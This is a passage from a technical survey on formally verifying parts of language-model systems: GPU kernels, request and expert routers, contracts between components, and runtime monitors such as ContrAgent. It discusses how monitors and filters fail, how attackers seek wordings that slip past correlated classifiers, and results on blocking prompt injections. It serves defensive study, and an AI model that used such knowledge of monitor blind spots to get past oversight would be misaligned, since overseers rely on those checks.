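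The agents can't make their task easier by proving a weaker theorem, because fixed definitions generate the theorem statement from the task. LARK uses an AI model to diagnose failed proofs, and it misclassified a correct kernel as buggy three times. Such errors waste effort but can't produce a false certificate.

### What LARK verified

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on 12 simple kernels that each perform one operation and on five that fuse several, including FlashAttention. With the model GLM 5.3, LARK verified 10 of the 12 simple kernels in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia GPUs. It also verified 10 in HIP, for AMD GPUs, and nine in CUDA, Nvidia's main programming language. With Claude Opus 5.5 it verified all five fused kernels, but with GLM 5.3 it verified only one. Every failure occurred because LARK ran out of attempts or money before completing a proof, which is not evidence that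 the kernel was wrong. Opus read an average of 107 million tokens for each fused kernel's proof, which is affordable for a kernel that runs in thousands of data centres but not for one that a developer plans to use once.

The researchers also made 42 faulty kernels, each by changing one thing in a verified kernel, for example by removing a barrier or altering a loop bound. LARK rejected all 42.

LARK verified nine of ten kernels taken from open-source projects, most of them from software that companies use to run language models. It found a real race in the tenth, a softmax kernel from the project llm.c. In the kernel's last pass, a thread can read an output cell while another thread writes to it. The kernel discards the value it read, so the output is right and no comparison of outputs could reveal the race. LARK still rejects the kernel, because LARK's condition does not depend on whether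 the kernel uses the value. After a one-line change that removed the race, LARK verified this kernel too.

These results don't quite apply to the software that companies run, because the researchers had to adapt every kernel first. Most changes only rearranged the code, but in nine of the ten kernels, some altered what the code does. In one kernel from vLLM, a popular program for serving models, they removed the step that unpacks compressed 4-bit weights, so the theorem for that kernel doesn't cover the unpacking.

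LARK also uses an idealized model of the GPU. Its arithmetic is exact, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 1, and the theorem gives no bound on rounding error, which Zhang and colleagues leave to tests. Memory in the model is unlimited, so a kernel that writes past the end of its output could still get a certificate, although on a real GPU it might overwrite other data. The theorem doesn't cover inputs with NaNs, so it wouldn't rule out the most common fault in Shah and Shrestha's audit. LARK rejects kernels that use certain newer features, such as copying data in the background while the threads compute.

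### Exact arithmetic or real rounding

Older tools prove much less. GPUVerify, described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, automatically proves that a kernel has no data races, but not that it computes the right function.

Volta, the tool that Driscoll and colleagues first presented in November 2025, compares a fast kernel with a simple one. It runs both with symbols in place of numbers, which gives a formula for every output. For a softmax of two scores a and b, with M as the larger of the two, the formulas for the first probability are:

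simple kernel: exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

fast kernel: exp(a − M) / (exp(a − M) + exp(b − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by exp(M) gives the first. Volta finds such equalities without help from a person or an AI model, and it took less than three minutes for each kernel in the tests. It runs the threads in only one order, which is enough because the researchers proved that any other order leads to the same formulas if there is no race. Volta also rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known Nvidia tutorial because they relied on neighbouring threads moving in step, which Nvidia has since stopped guaranteeing.

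Volta is fast because of its restrictions. It checks a kernel for one fixed input size, and the kernel's path through the code can't depend on the data. In the tests, it compared only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the other blocks behave the same way. The reference is also a kernel, which someone has to write correctly.

Volta and LARK both use exact arithmetic, which lets a kernel add numbers in any order. In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) instead prove that a kernel returns the same single-precision number as PyTorch's formula. This reveals differences that exact arithmetic hides. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returned its input unless the input was below zero. Single precision has a negative zero, which isn't below zero, so for that input the kernel returned −0 where the specification required +0. That difference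 rarely matters, but a difference in handling NaNs might. For a softmax, GPT-5.6 Terra repeatedly used a maximum function that ignores NaNs, while the specification passes them on, and the check rejected all five attempts.

Lean has no exact description of how a GPU rounds the exponential function, so Browne and colleagues treat it as an unknown function that appears in both the kernel and the specification. If both apply it to the same number and use the result in the same way, they agree whatever the function is. This assumes that both use the same exponential in practice, which may be false if they run on different types of processor.

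Opus 5 proved equivalence for all 30 kernels in the test. Those proofs cover a sequential version of each kernel and assume that the parallel version has no races. A separate tool, VerCors, has to prove that there are no races or out-of-bounds accesses. It succeeded for 23 kernels, and 22 had both proofs. The results also depend on the correctness of an SMT solver and of the program that translates CUDA into Lean.

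Demanding identical numbers makes the order of additions part of the specification, so a fast kernel that splits up a long sum will usually fail, even if its answer is more accurate. The proof also doesn't show that the specification itself is accurate. If the specification computes (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 in that order in single precision, a correct kernel has to return 0, although the exact answer is 1. Developers of fast kernels probably need a proof that the error stays below a useful limit, and none of these systems provides one.

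Koska, Koska and Koska (2026), in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, return to exact arithmetic but cover more of what modern kernels do. Their Lean model defines which writes a thread may see when it reads from memory, including data that the GPU copies in the background. They used this model to prove a simple FlashAttention kernel correct. They also verified a sequence of three kernels for a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to one of two small networks. Volta can't handle such a layer because each token's path depends on the data.

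The researchers wrote these kernels by hand to keep them simple, but the proofs still take 34,034 lines for 454 instructions. They proved that if a kernel finishes, its result is right, but they did not prove that it finishes. The proofs also assume that the kernel never does anything that Nvidia's rules leave undefined, such as reading from a misaligned address.

| Method | What it proves | Arithmetic | What it leaves out |
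|---|---|---|---|
| GPUVerify | No data races | None | What the kernel computes |
| Volta | Two kernels compute the same function, with no races or deadlocks | Exact | Rounding, other input sizes, paths that depend on data |
| LARK | The kernel finishes and matches PyTorch, with no races | Exact | Rounding, NaNs, out-of-bounds access |
| Single-precision proofs in Lean, with VerCors | The kernel returns the same numbers as the specification; separately, no races or out-of-bounds access | Single precision | Reordered sums, how the GPU computes exponentials |
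| PTX model in Lean | Every run that finishes gives the right result | Exact | Rounding, whether the kernel finishes, undefined behaviour |

Two other recent systems deal with hardware features that are hard to model. *RESOLVE* (2026) tests whether a kernel always gives the same result, then proves that a simplified version with less parallelism is correct. This method doesn't need a formal description of every feature, but the link between the simplified version and the original kernel rests partly on tests. *SentryWard* (2026) handles kernels in which groups of threads do different jobs in the background. It checks that the threads use barriers and memory correctly, then compares the kernel's output with a reference, again in exact arithmetic.

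### Computing the model that was tested

Correct kernels ensure that the GPU computes the same model that was tested. Suppose the company that runs the shop's model tests it for months and then installs a faster attention kernel. The new kernel leaves out a division that keeps attention scores from growing too large, one of the bugs that *The Correctness Illusion* lists. The model's weights haven't changed, but the GPU now computes a different function, so the test results no longer apply. Requiring a proof that the new kernel computes attention correctly would have prevented this.

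Kernels proved equivalent in exact arithmetic can still give slightly different results because of rounding. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the system picks, and the rest of the reply may then change too. A company that changes its kernels should therefore repeat some of its tests, even if it has a proof for each new kernel.

Proving a kernel correct does not show that the model behaves well. If the tested model misleads customers about a shop's returns policy, a correct kernel will compute the same misleading replies.

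The refund monitor doesn't depend on kernels, but the classifier that reads the agent's replies runs on its own kernels. If a faulty kernel shifted the classifier's scores after the shop had set the threshold, the classifier could let bad replies through even if nobody had changed the shop's code.

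## Routers

Two parts of a language-model system are called "routers". A gateway receives each request and sends it to one of several models. An expert gate is part of a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many small networks called experts. The gate picks a few experts for each token. In both kinds of router, a trained component usually produces scores, and a short rule turns them into a choice. The rule is often simple enough to prove correct, but the scores are much harder to verify because nobody has an exact definition of a difficult question or of the right expert for a token.

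### Routing requests between models

Semantic Router is an open-source gateway from the vLLM project. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it separates scores from rules. One layer computes signals, which are facts or estimates about a request. Simple programs produce some signals in under a millisecond, for example by looking for a keyword or checking the user's permissions. Neural networks take 10 to 120 milliseconds to estimate others, such as the topic. A second layer combines the signals with "and", "or" and "not" to select a rule. Each rule has its own list of allowed models, and if the list has several, another algorithm picks one.

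Developers write the rules in a small language, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*. Every signal has a score from 0 to 1 and fires if the score exceeds a threshold. The gateway tries the routes in order of priority and takes the first one whose condition holds.

In the main example, a "math" signal leads to a maths model with priority 200, and a "science" signal leads to a science model with priority 100. A user asks about the probability of quantum tunnelling, and the topic classifier gives 0.52 for math and 0.89 for science. Both scores are above the 0.5 threshold, so both signals fire. The question goes to the maths model because it has the higher priority, although the classifier was far more confident about science. The gateway has followed its rules, and the original compiler gave no warning.

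### Which conflicts a compiler can find

The language has no loops, recursion or changing state, which makes its programs easy to analyse. How much a compiler can determine about a conflict depends on where the signals come from.

Some signals are plain facts, such as whether the user belongs to the group "staff". Logic alone is enough to check routes that use only these signals. If one route requires "staff" and a lower-priority route requires "staff and manager", the router will never choose the second, and a solver can prove this without testing any requests.

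Other signals compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text as a direction in space. The signal fires if the request's direction is close enough to a reference direction, so the requests that trigger it lie in a round cap on a sphere. Closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For thresholds t_1 and t_2, two caps overlap exactly when

angle between the two centres < arccos(t_1) + arccos(t_2)

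With both thresholds at 0.8, each cap reaches about 37 degrees from its centre. The caps overlap if their centres are less than about 74 degrees apart, or equivalently if the centres' similarity is above 0.28. If the caps don't overlap, no request can trigger both signals. If they do, the overlap might not contain any real sentence, so the compiler can only warn of a possible conflict. The compiler also needs the embedding model to compute the centres, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* that most build systems don't run models at that stage.

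The topic classifier in the quantum example is harder still, because its boundary has no simple shape. Liu and colleagues say that whether two such signals conflict is undecidable unless one knows which requests will arrive. Strictly speaking, it is decidable whether any request up to a given length triggers both signals, because there are finitely many such requests. But there are too many to try, and bounds through a large network are too loose to help. The compiler can check that the two signals don't list the same category, but the signals in this example list different categories and still fire together. Developers therefore have to rely on testing. The language lets them list sample questions with the routes they expect, and a wrong route for the quantum question would reveal the conflict.

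### Removing conflicts

A developer can also prevent two signals from firing together by putting them in an exclusive group. For embedding signals, the gateway then uses the softmax formula to turn the similarities into shares that add up to 1. With similarities of 0.52 for math, 0.89 for science and 0.31 for a third signal, and a temperature of 0.1, the shares are about 0.02, 0.97 and 0.003, so only science exceeds 0.5. The paper prints 0.24, 0.72 and 0.04, which don't follow from the formula.

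A threshold of 1/2 ensures that at most one signal in a group fires, because two shares above 1/2 would add up to more than 1. If no share exceeds 1/2, the request goes to a default. Liu and colleagues state that any threshold above 1/k is enough for a group of k signals, which is true for two signals but not for three. For example, similarities of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.65 give shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and two of these exceed 1/3. vLLM (2026) released exclusive groups in version 0.3 in June, where the gateway chooses one signal from each group.

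Another method is to write the policy as a decision tree, a chain of "if", "else if" and "else" branches. The first branch might send requests that trigger both math and science to a physics model, the next might handle math alone, and so on. The compiler rejects a tree with no final "else" or with a branch that no request can reach. Every request therefore ends in exactly one branch, whatever the scores are. These two checks would still accept a tree without a branch for the overlap, in which the math model would again get the quantum question, so whoever writes the policy has to think of that case. Liu and colleagues left decision trees to future work, and Chen and colleagues have since described prototypes.

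### A rule for payment requests

Suppose the shop has tested one model thoroughly and wants only that model to handle payment requests. It writes two routes, and any request that matches neither goes to a general model:

```
ROUTE payments {
  PRIORITY 300
  WHEN domain("payment")
  MODEL "approved"
}
ROUTE easy_questions {
  PRIORITY 200
  WHEN complexity("simple")
  MODEL "small"
}
```

The property to prove is that whenever the payment signal fires, the gateway chooses the approved model. With two signals there are four cases:

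| Payment fires | Simple fires | Model, payments first | Model, easy questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | approved | small |
| yes | no | approved | approved |
| no | yes | small | small |
| no | no | general | general |

With payments first, the property holds in both cases where the payment signal fires. Swapping the priorities makes it fail in the first row, which a solver would return as a counterexample. Solvers can run the same check on policies with too many signals to list by hand.

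Now a customer writes, "My lamp arrived in pieces. What can you do for me?" The classifier gives "payment" a score of 0.41, so the question goes to the small model, which offers a refund. The theorem still holds because the signal didn't fire. Proving that every payment request reaches the approved model would require an exact definition of a payment request. The shop can only estimate how often the classifier misses one. Chen and colleagues likewise say that their compiler can guarantee the decision for given scores, but not that the scores are right.

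An exclusive group could make such misses more common. Suppose a customer asks whether a lamp takes LED bulbs and also wants 40 dollars back. If "product question" has a similarity of 0.85 and "payment" 0.75, their shares at a temperature of 0.1 are 0.73 and 0.27, so the payment signal doesn't fire. The shop should keep the payment signal out of any exclusive group and try its route first.

The proof must also cover everything that can change the model after the route is chosen. For example, version 0.3 of Semantic Router can keep a conversation on one model while a tool call is in progress. This is generally sensible, but if a customer asks for a refund during the call, the payment route may specify a different model from the one the conversation is locked to. A backup model that takes over during an outage may also differ from the one the route specifies.

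A safer design applies the rule to the refund call instead of the customer's message. The shop could give the refund tool only to the approved model, or have the action monitor deny refund calls from any other model. The system records which model wrote each call, so this rule needs no classifier. The customer with the broken lamp might then have to ask again, but the small model couldn't issue the refund.

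### Checking a router that somebody else runs

Many companies rent access to models through a routing service, and they can't see what happens inside it. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIROUTER*, define three ways in which such a service could cheat its clients:

| Failure | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible selection | A medical question goes to a cheap model instead of a specialist one | Selection proof |
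| Unendorsed rewriting | The service deletes an instruction or inserts advertising | Rewrite proof |
| Unfaithful relay | The service alters the reply, or sells a cheap model's reply as a premium one's | Serving certificate |

VeriRouter uses zero-knowledge proofs so that the service can keep its selection data and hidden instructions secret. These proofs show a client that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The service first publishes commitments, short codes that make any later change to the secret data detectable. An independent auditor inspects the data itself and endorses the commitments.

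For a request R, a model M and a reply Y, the client wants to know that some rewritten request R' exists for which:

M ∈ eligible(R) and R' ∈ rewrites(R) and Y = M(R')

The service searches a private index of earlier questions, each with a model attached, for those most similar to R. The models attached to those questions are eligible. The selection proof shows that the service ran this search correctly and that M is eligible. The rewrite proof shows that R' contains all the client's messages, unchanged and in order, and that every addition comes from an endorsed collection. The company that runs M signs a certificate that links the model's name, the reply and a commitment to R'. The rewrite proof uses the same commitment, so the service can't use one rewrite in the proof and send the model a different one.

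The search was the slow part to prove. It relies on a priority queue, a list from which the program always removes the best item. A general-purpose prover repeats every operation and tracks the whole queue. VeriRouter checks only that the insertions and removals could have come from a correct queue: each item is accounted for once, each removed item was the best one present, and the items left at the end are in order. For example, if the program inserts 5 and 8, it must remove 8 first. For 100,000 operations, this proof took 66 seconds, compared with 57 minutes for SP1, the only general-purpose prover that finished.

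On average, a complete selection proof took 21.9 seconds and a rewrite proof 4.2 seconds on a server with 32 virtual processors. The client can check everything in about 12 milliseconds. Most of the proving happens while the model writes, which shortens the delay. With a new selection at every turn, VeriRouter added 4.08 seconds (14%) to an average turn of 28.7 seconds. If the client kept the first turn's model for the whole conversation, it added an average of 0.11 seconds.

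These figures depend on slow replies. If the shop's model answered in five seconds, little of the proof could be completed during the reply, and the customer might wait another 20 seconds for a verified answer. Keeping the first model for the whole conversation avoids most of this delay, but a customer who starts with a question about bulbs would stay on the small model when the conversation turns to a refund.

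The shop may need only the certificate for its payment rule. The model's provider can produce the certificate in about 4 milliseconds, and the signature names the model, so the shop can check that it is the approved one. The selection proof is more useful to clients who don't know in advance which model they should get.

The guarantee depends on the companies running the models being honest and not colluding with the routing service. A dishonest provider could sign a false certificate. Yao and colleagues also leave the quality of the index to the auditor. VeriRouter will prove that the service followed the index even if the index links medical questions to a poor model.

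### Choosing experts for each token

An expert gate makes its choice in every mixture-of-experts layer, for every token. As *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes, the gate usually multiplies the token's internal representation by a matrix of learned weights and applies the softmax, which gives each expert i a score p_i. The layer then runs the K experts with the highest scores. If S is the set of these experts, the layer adds up their outputs with the weights

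w_i = p_i / Σ_{j in S} p_j

Suppose four experts have scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and K is 2. The layer runs the first two experts, with weights of about 0.57 and 0.43.

This rule is easy to specify and to prove, and the GPU proofs by Koska and colleagues include a layer of this kind. A more useful question is whether a small change in the input can change the choice. Let γ be the gap between the K-th highest score and the next one. In the example, γ is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. *ReMoE* (2026) proves the following condition:

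if every score changes by less than γ/2, the same K experts are chosen

Every chosen expert starts at 0.30 or more, and the others start at 0.20 or less. Each changes by less than 0.05, so the chosen experts stay above 0.25, the others stay below it, and the router's choice remains the same. With changes of 0.06, the second expert could fall to 0.24 while the third rises to 0.26, and the router would choose the third instead of the second.

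The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) points out for a similar result. If the first score rises to 0.48 and the last falls to 0.02, both changes exceed 0.05, but the router still chooses the same experts. Their weights do change, to about 0.62 and 0.38, so the output can change even when the choice of experts doesn't.

It is hard to prove that the scores change so little, because they depend on all the earlier layers and provable bounds become loose with depth. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that an error which is harmless for one token can change the experts for another whose gap is small. If an early layer switches experts, its output can jump, which may change the scores in later layers enough to switch experts there too. *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning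 via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025) found that safe behaviour can depend on which experts are active.

### Certifying a pool of experts

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, perturbed the input of two mixture-of-experts models and found that more than half of the tokens got a different set of experts. Their method, CertMoE, therefore allows some changes of expert and tries to certify that the model's answer stays the same. It applies to models that sort texts into categories. If the shop's gateway used such a model to detect payment requests, a certificate with radius 2 would mean that replacing any two words of a given message would not change the label, although the label could still be wrong.

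CertMoE builds on randomised smoothing, which turns a classifier into a vote. A program hides a random 20% of the words in a text, asks the model for a label, and repeats this with other words hidden. The most common label wins. A changed word can influence only the copies in which it is visible. If a text has n words, s of them stay visible and an attacker changes d, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

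Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n.

CertMoE first applies this idea to the experts. In each layer, it finds the K experts that receive the most tokens from the sentence, and repeats this for many masked copies. It then ranks the experts by how often they are in the top K. The first Z experts in this ranking, where Z is larger than K, form the certified pool. The proof resembles the one for the margin condition, but compares the top K experts with those outside the pool. In the example with four experts, a pool of three would widen the gap from 0.10 to 0.20 (0.30 − 0.10). If the gap is large enough for a given number of changed words, no expert outside the pool can enter the top K.

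CertMoE then restricts every layer to its pool and uses a second vote to certify the label of this smaller network. The final radius is the smallest one found at any stage:

d = min(d_1, …, d_L, d_label)

Here d_1 to d_L are the radii for the L layers. If three layers have radii of 3, 1 and 2 words and the label has a radius of 4, the certificate covers one changed word. The certificate can fail because the votes are random samples, and Wang and colleagues set the total probability of failure to 10%.

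They count how many texts receive a certificate of at least one word, and how many of those certificates three standard attacks can break. They don't report certified accuracy or the average radius, which they consider misleading when the experts can change. The table shows the results on 100 sentences from film reviews for RanMASK, an existing smoothing method, alone and with CertMoE added.

| Model | Certified, RanMASK | Broken, RanMASK | Certified, with CertMoE | Broken, with CertMoE |
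|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 31 | 64 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89 | 35 | 44 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94 | 34 | 38 | 0 |

CertMoE issued fewer certificates and roughly doubled the computation, but the attacks broke far fewer of its certificates. With another smoothing method, however, the share of broken certificates for Qwen on news articles fell only from 17.9% to 17.3%.

The results depended heavily on the size of the pool. When Wang and colleagues required exactly the same experts, no sentence received a certificate. The result in the table for Qwen, which has 60 experts per layer, used a pool of 12. With a pool of 24, the attacks broke 45% of the certificates, more than without CertMoE. A valid theorem with a 10% failure probability should hold for either pool size, so at least one of its assumptions probably fails in practice.

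There are two likely sources of error. The first is an estimate used in the proof. With 20% of the words hidden, a changed word is visible in 80% of the copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. To avoid this, the proof multiplies Δ by a factor for how strongly the visible changes affect the result. Wang and colleagues estimate this factor from random samples, although it depends on words the attacker hasn't chosen yet. The second is the pool, which contains the experts that a sentence uses most often. A single token can still choose an expert outside the pool, and then the restricted network no longer computes the same function as the full model.

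## Combining component guarantees with contracts

Every proof about a component assumes something about its surroundings. A decoder's masks are correct only for the vocabulary they were built for, and the refund monitor's decisions are correct only if the order database is accurate. To conclude anything about a whole refund, the shop has to check that the assumptions in each component's proof hold.

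Engineers combine component guarantees using contracts. A contract pairs an assumption A about a component's surroundings with a guarantee G that the component must meet when A holds. A component satisfies its contract if all its possible behaviours satisfy A ⇒ G, so the contract requires nothing of the component when A is false.

Suppose component 1 passes its output to component 2, and each satisfies its contract. The composition rule is:

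if G1 ⇒ A2, then A1 ⇒ (G1 and G2)

If A1 holds, component 1 ensures G1. G1 implies A2, so component 2 ensures G2. The same argument works for any number of components in a row.

### A chain with a broken link

The refund agent's router, decoder and monitor could have these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Its list of models is correct | The chosen model uses vocabulary V |
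| Decoder | The model uses vocabulary V | Every finished call has an order number and an amount from 1 to 100 dollars |
| Monitor | The call gives its amount in dollars, and the shop's records are correct | Every call it passes on obeys the four refund rules |

The router guarantees exactly what the decoder assumes. The decoder's guarantee covers what the monitor assumes about the call, but no component guarantees that the records are correct, so the whole chain still assumes this. If the model list and the records are correct, every call that reaches the payment tool through the monitor obeys the rules.

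Now the shop switches to a payment provider that counts in cents. A developer changes the decoder's schema to match, so that an amount is a whole number from 100 to 10,000, but nobody changes the monitor. Each component still does what its developer intended, and the field is still called "amount". But the decoder now guarantees an amount in cents while the monitor still assumes one in dollars, so the guarantee no longer implies the assumption.

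For the broken lamp, the model correctly writes 4000, in cents, but the monitor reads this as 4,000 dollars and denies the call. The only number within both ranges is 100, which the monitor reads as 100 dollars and the payment tool as one dollar. The opposite mismatch would cost the shop far more. If the monitor counted in cents and the payment tool in dollars, the monitor would approve 4000 as 40 dollars and the tool would pay out 4,000 dollars.

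Proofs about the separate components can't reveal this error, but writing the unit into both contracts does, because the implication then visibly fails. The shop could repair the chain with a small converter that takes an amount in cents, rejects it unless it is a multiple of 100, and otherwise converts it to dollars and passes it to the monitor.

Contracts also limit how much the shop has to recheck after a change. A new component can replace an old one if it assumes no more than the old one and guarantees at least as much. For example, if the shop lowers the monitor's limit to 50 dollars, every call that passes is also within the old limit, so anything that relied on that limit still works.

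### Contracts over a whole session

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply contracts to the sequence of tool calls that an agent makes in a session. In their system, ContrAgent, the assumption concerns things the agent doesn't control, such as tool results and permissions. The guarantee is a formula in temporal logic. Two guarantees for a refund agent might be:

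no refund until approval

always (refund → eventually a message to the customer)

During the session, each contract has one of three verdicts:

- FAIL: the agent has broken the guarantee, and nothing later can repair it.
- IDLE: the assumption has failed for good, so the guarantee no longer applies.
- ACTIVE: neither has happened.

A contract marked ACTIVE has been neither satisfied nor violated yet. If the agent proposes a refund before approval, the first contract changes to FAIL immediately and ContrAgent blocks the call. If the agent pays an approved refund but hasn't yet written to the customer, the second contract stays ACTIVE because the agent may still write. It changes to FAIL only if the session ends without a message, and by then the refund has already been paid. Blocking can't enforce a duty to do something eventually, so ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties before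 the session closes.

An IDLE verdict could be dangerous, because an agent could make any payment once its permission service had broken down. ContrAgent therefore also blocks events that would make an assumption fail permanently.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on live customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare. Written procedures allowed some of these tasks and forbade others.

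| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The contracts caught less in recorded runs, flagging about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs by 23 models and only 54.7% of the 95 unsafe runs by the model in the table. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to rules their contracts don't cover.

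ContrAgent also reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% in a replay of recorded prompt injections. For this test, it took its list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's solutions, which a shop wouldn't have. Most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call.

ContrAgent checks each contract separately against the same session. The researchers leave the composition of contracts across several agents to future work.

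### Adding up failure rates

Some assumptions hold only most of the time. Suppose that for each refund call, the database names the wrong owner with probability at most 0.001, the recorded confirmation is wrong with probability at most 0.002, and the call bypasses the monitor with probability at most 0.0005. The probability that at least one assumption fails is then at most

0.001 + 0.002 + 0.0005 = 0.0035

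This is the union bound, which doesn't require the failures to be independent. A call with two failures counts twice in the sum, so the sum can be too high but never too low. In 100,000 calls, the shop should expect at most 100 + 200 + 50 = 350 calls with a failed assumption. If the failures were independent, the expected number would still be 349.65, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 200.

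The figure of 350 is an average over many possible runs of 100,000 calls, and a faulty database update could cause hundreds of failures in one afternoon. Not every failed assumption leads to a wrong refund.

### Filters with the same blind spots

The union bound applies when a single failure is enough to cause harm. If harm requires two failures at once, it is tempting to multiply their probabilities. Suppose the shop runs two classifiers on its agent's replies, and each misses 5% of harmful ones. The correct formula is:

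P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the errors are independent, the second filter misses 5% of the harmful replies that the first misses, so 0.25% get past both, or 25 of 10,000. If the second filter misses everything that the first misses, 5% get past both, or 500 of 10,000. Without evidence about the overlap, the shop can rely only on the two filters together missing no more than 5%.

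The two classifiers are quite likely to miss many of the same replies if they were trained on similar examples or started from the same model, and an attacker will look for wordings that get past both. The shop can estimate this overlap by running both classifiers on the same labelled replies and counting those that both miss.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an even simpler example. If a tool fails to redact personal data with probability p, running it again on the same file leaves the risk at p rather than reducing it to p², because the tool will probably miss the same data again.

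Their method computes the worst case for a whole series of actions. Suppose an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and emails the merged file to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks something if A is sensitive and redaction fails, or if B is sensitive:

if independent: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

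worst case: min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3

In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive and B is not. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email if it used the worst-case risk, but would let it through if it calculated the risk assuming independence.

For longer series, a computer has to search for the worst case. With n uncertain facts there are 2^n combinations of true and false, so an exact search soon takes too long. The faster method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues tracks only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. The search covers the numbers from every real distribution, plus some that pass the method's checks but that no real distribution could produce. Its answer may therefore be too high but is never too low.

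The tests used recorded runs of agents that use shell commands and other tools. On 197 shell runs with a 20% risk limit, the method blocked exactly the runs that the exact search would have blocked, in an average of 0.22 seconds. A method that assumes independence caught only 60% of them. Much of the gap arose because this second method drew values from within each probability range instead of using the upper end, not because it assumed independence. In a later test with the upper ends, it caught 95.8% at a 20% limit and 83.0% at a 50% limit.

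The test used randomly generated probabilities and left out runs too complicated for the exact search, so it measures how accurate the calculation is, not how many real leaks the calculation prevents.

The bound also becomes useless in long sessions. If an agent merges 50 files and each is sensitive with probability 0.02, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 50 × 0.02 = 1, so the monitor would block it at any limit below 1. If the files were independent, the probability would be about 0.64. The method assumes that attackers can't make the tools fail more often, which is reasonable for a tool that sees only trusted data but doubtful for a classifier that reads text written by an attacker.

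### Whether safety requires three layers

In a position paper from May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single guardrail can make an agent safe. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three residents and bring them water if they need it. They divide its safety into three layers:

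| Layer | What it checks | What it needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The plan follows the request and the rules | Request and policies | Rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | Conditions are ones the robot is certified for | Sensor data | Blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | The robot moves safely | Position and speed, continuously | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

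Each layer has a contract whose guarantee implies the next layer's assumption. The argument for three layers is that different information becomes available at different times. The rules are known before the robot starts, the state of the rooms is known only once it has sensor data, and its exact path is known only while it moves. A check made at the start can't account for a resident who steps into the corridor later.

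If U, O and F are the events that the three layers keep their guarantees, the chain rule of probability gives:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)

With the paper's illustrative numbers, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 0.857. The formula is correct, but it holds for any three events in any order, including three checks inside one program, so it is no evidence for separate layers. Bensalem and colleagues reply that separate layers make each factor measurable. That is a practical advantage, but logging the three checks separately might make the factors measurable too.

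Another of the paper's formulas is wrong because it gives an upper bound on safety, which the paper presents as a better lower bound. The formula starts from the union bound, which gives a safety of at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77, and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This overcorrects for cases in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact calculation gives 0.826. This "exact" value also differs from the 0.857 above because the two calculations use conflicting inputs. The chain-rule numbers imply that the first two layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, but the other calculation uses 2%.

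Whether three layers are "required" depends on how one counts layers. The proof assumes that a system must approve the plan before observing the world, judge the conditions from real observations, and check movement as it happens. The conclusion is that a design with fewer than three stages must violate one of these demands or "implicitly reconstruct the three-stage structure". A single program that makes three checks at different times therefore counts as three layers, which makes the claim almost impossible to refute.

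The refund monitor shows that the first demand doesn't apply to every system. Just before payment, it checks both a policy (the 100-dollar limit) and a fact about the world (who owns the order) in a single step. Nothing irreversible happens earlier, so the shop loses nothing by waiting until then to check. There is also no movement for a third layer to control. The paper's argument does support the narrower conclusion that a system needs a check at each point where new information could reveal a danger.

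Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their design. Nobody has a good way to estimate its probabilities, since each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones, and a new model requires new estimates. If several layers use the same language model, one flaw in it could make them all fail at once. Ordinary contracts guarantee nothing once an assumption is violated, even slightly. The researchers would like guarantees that weaken gradually, but this requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which doesn't yet exist. The design also covers only one agent. With several, it would have to trace each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it.

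### Combining proofs with tests

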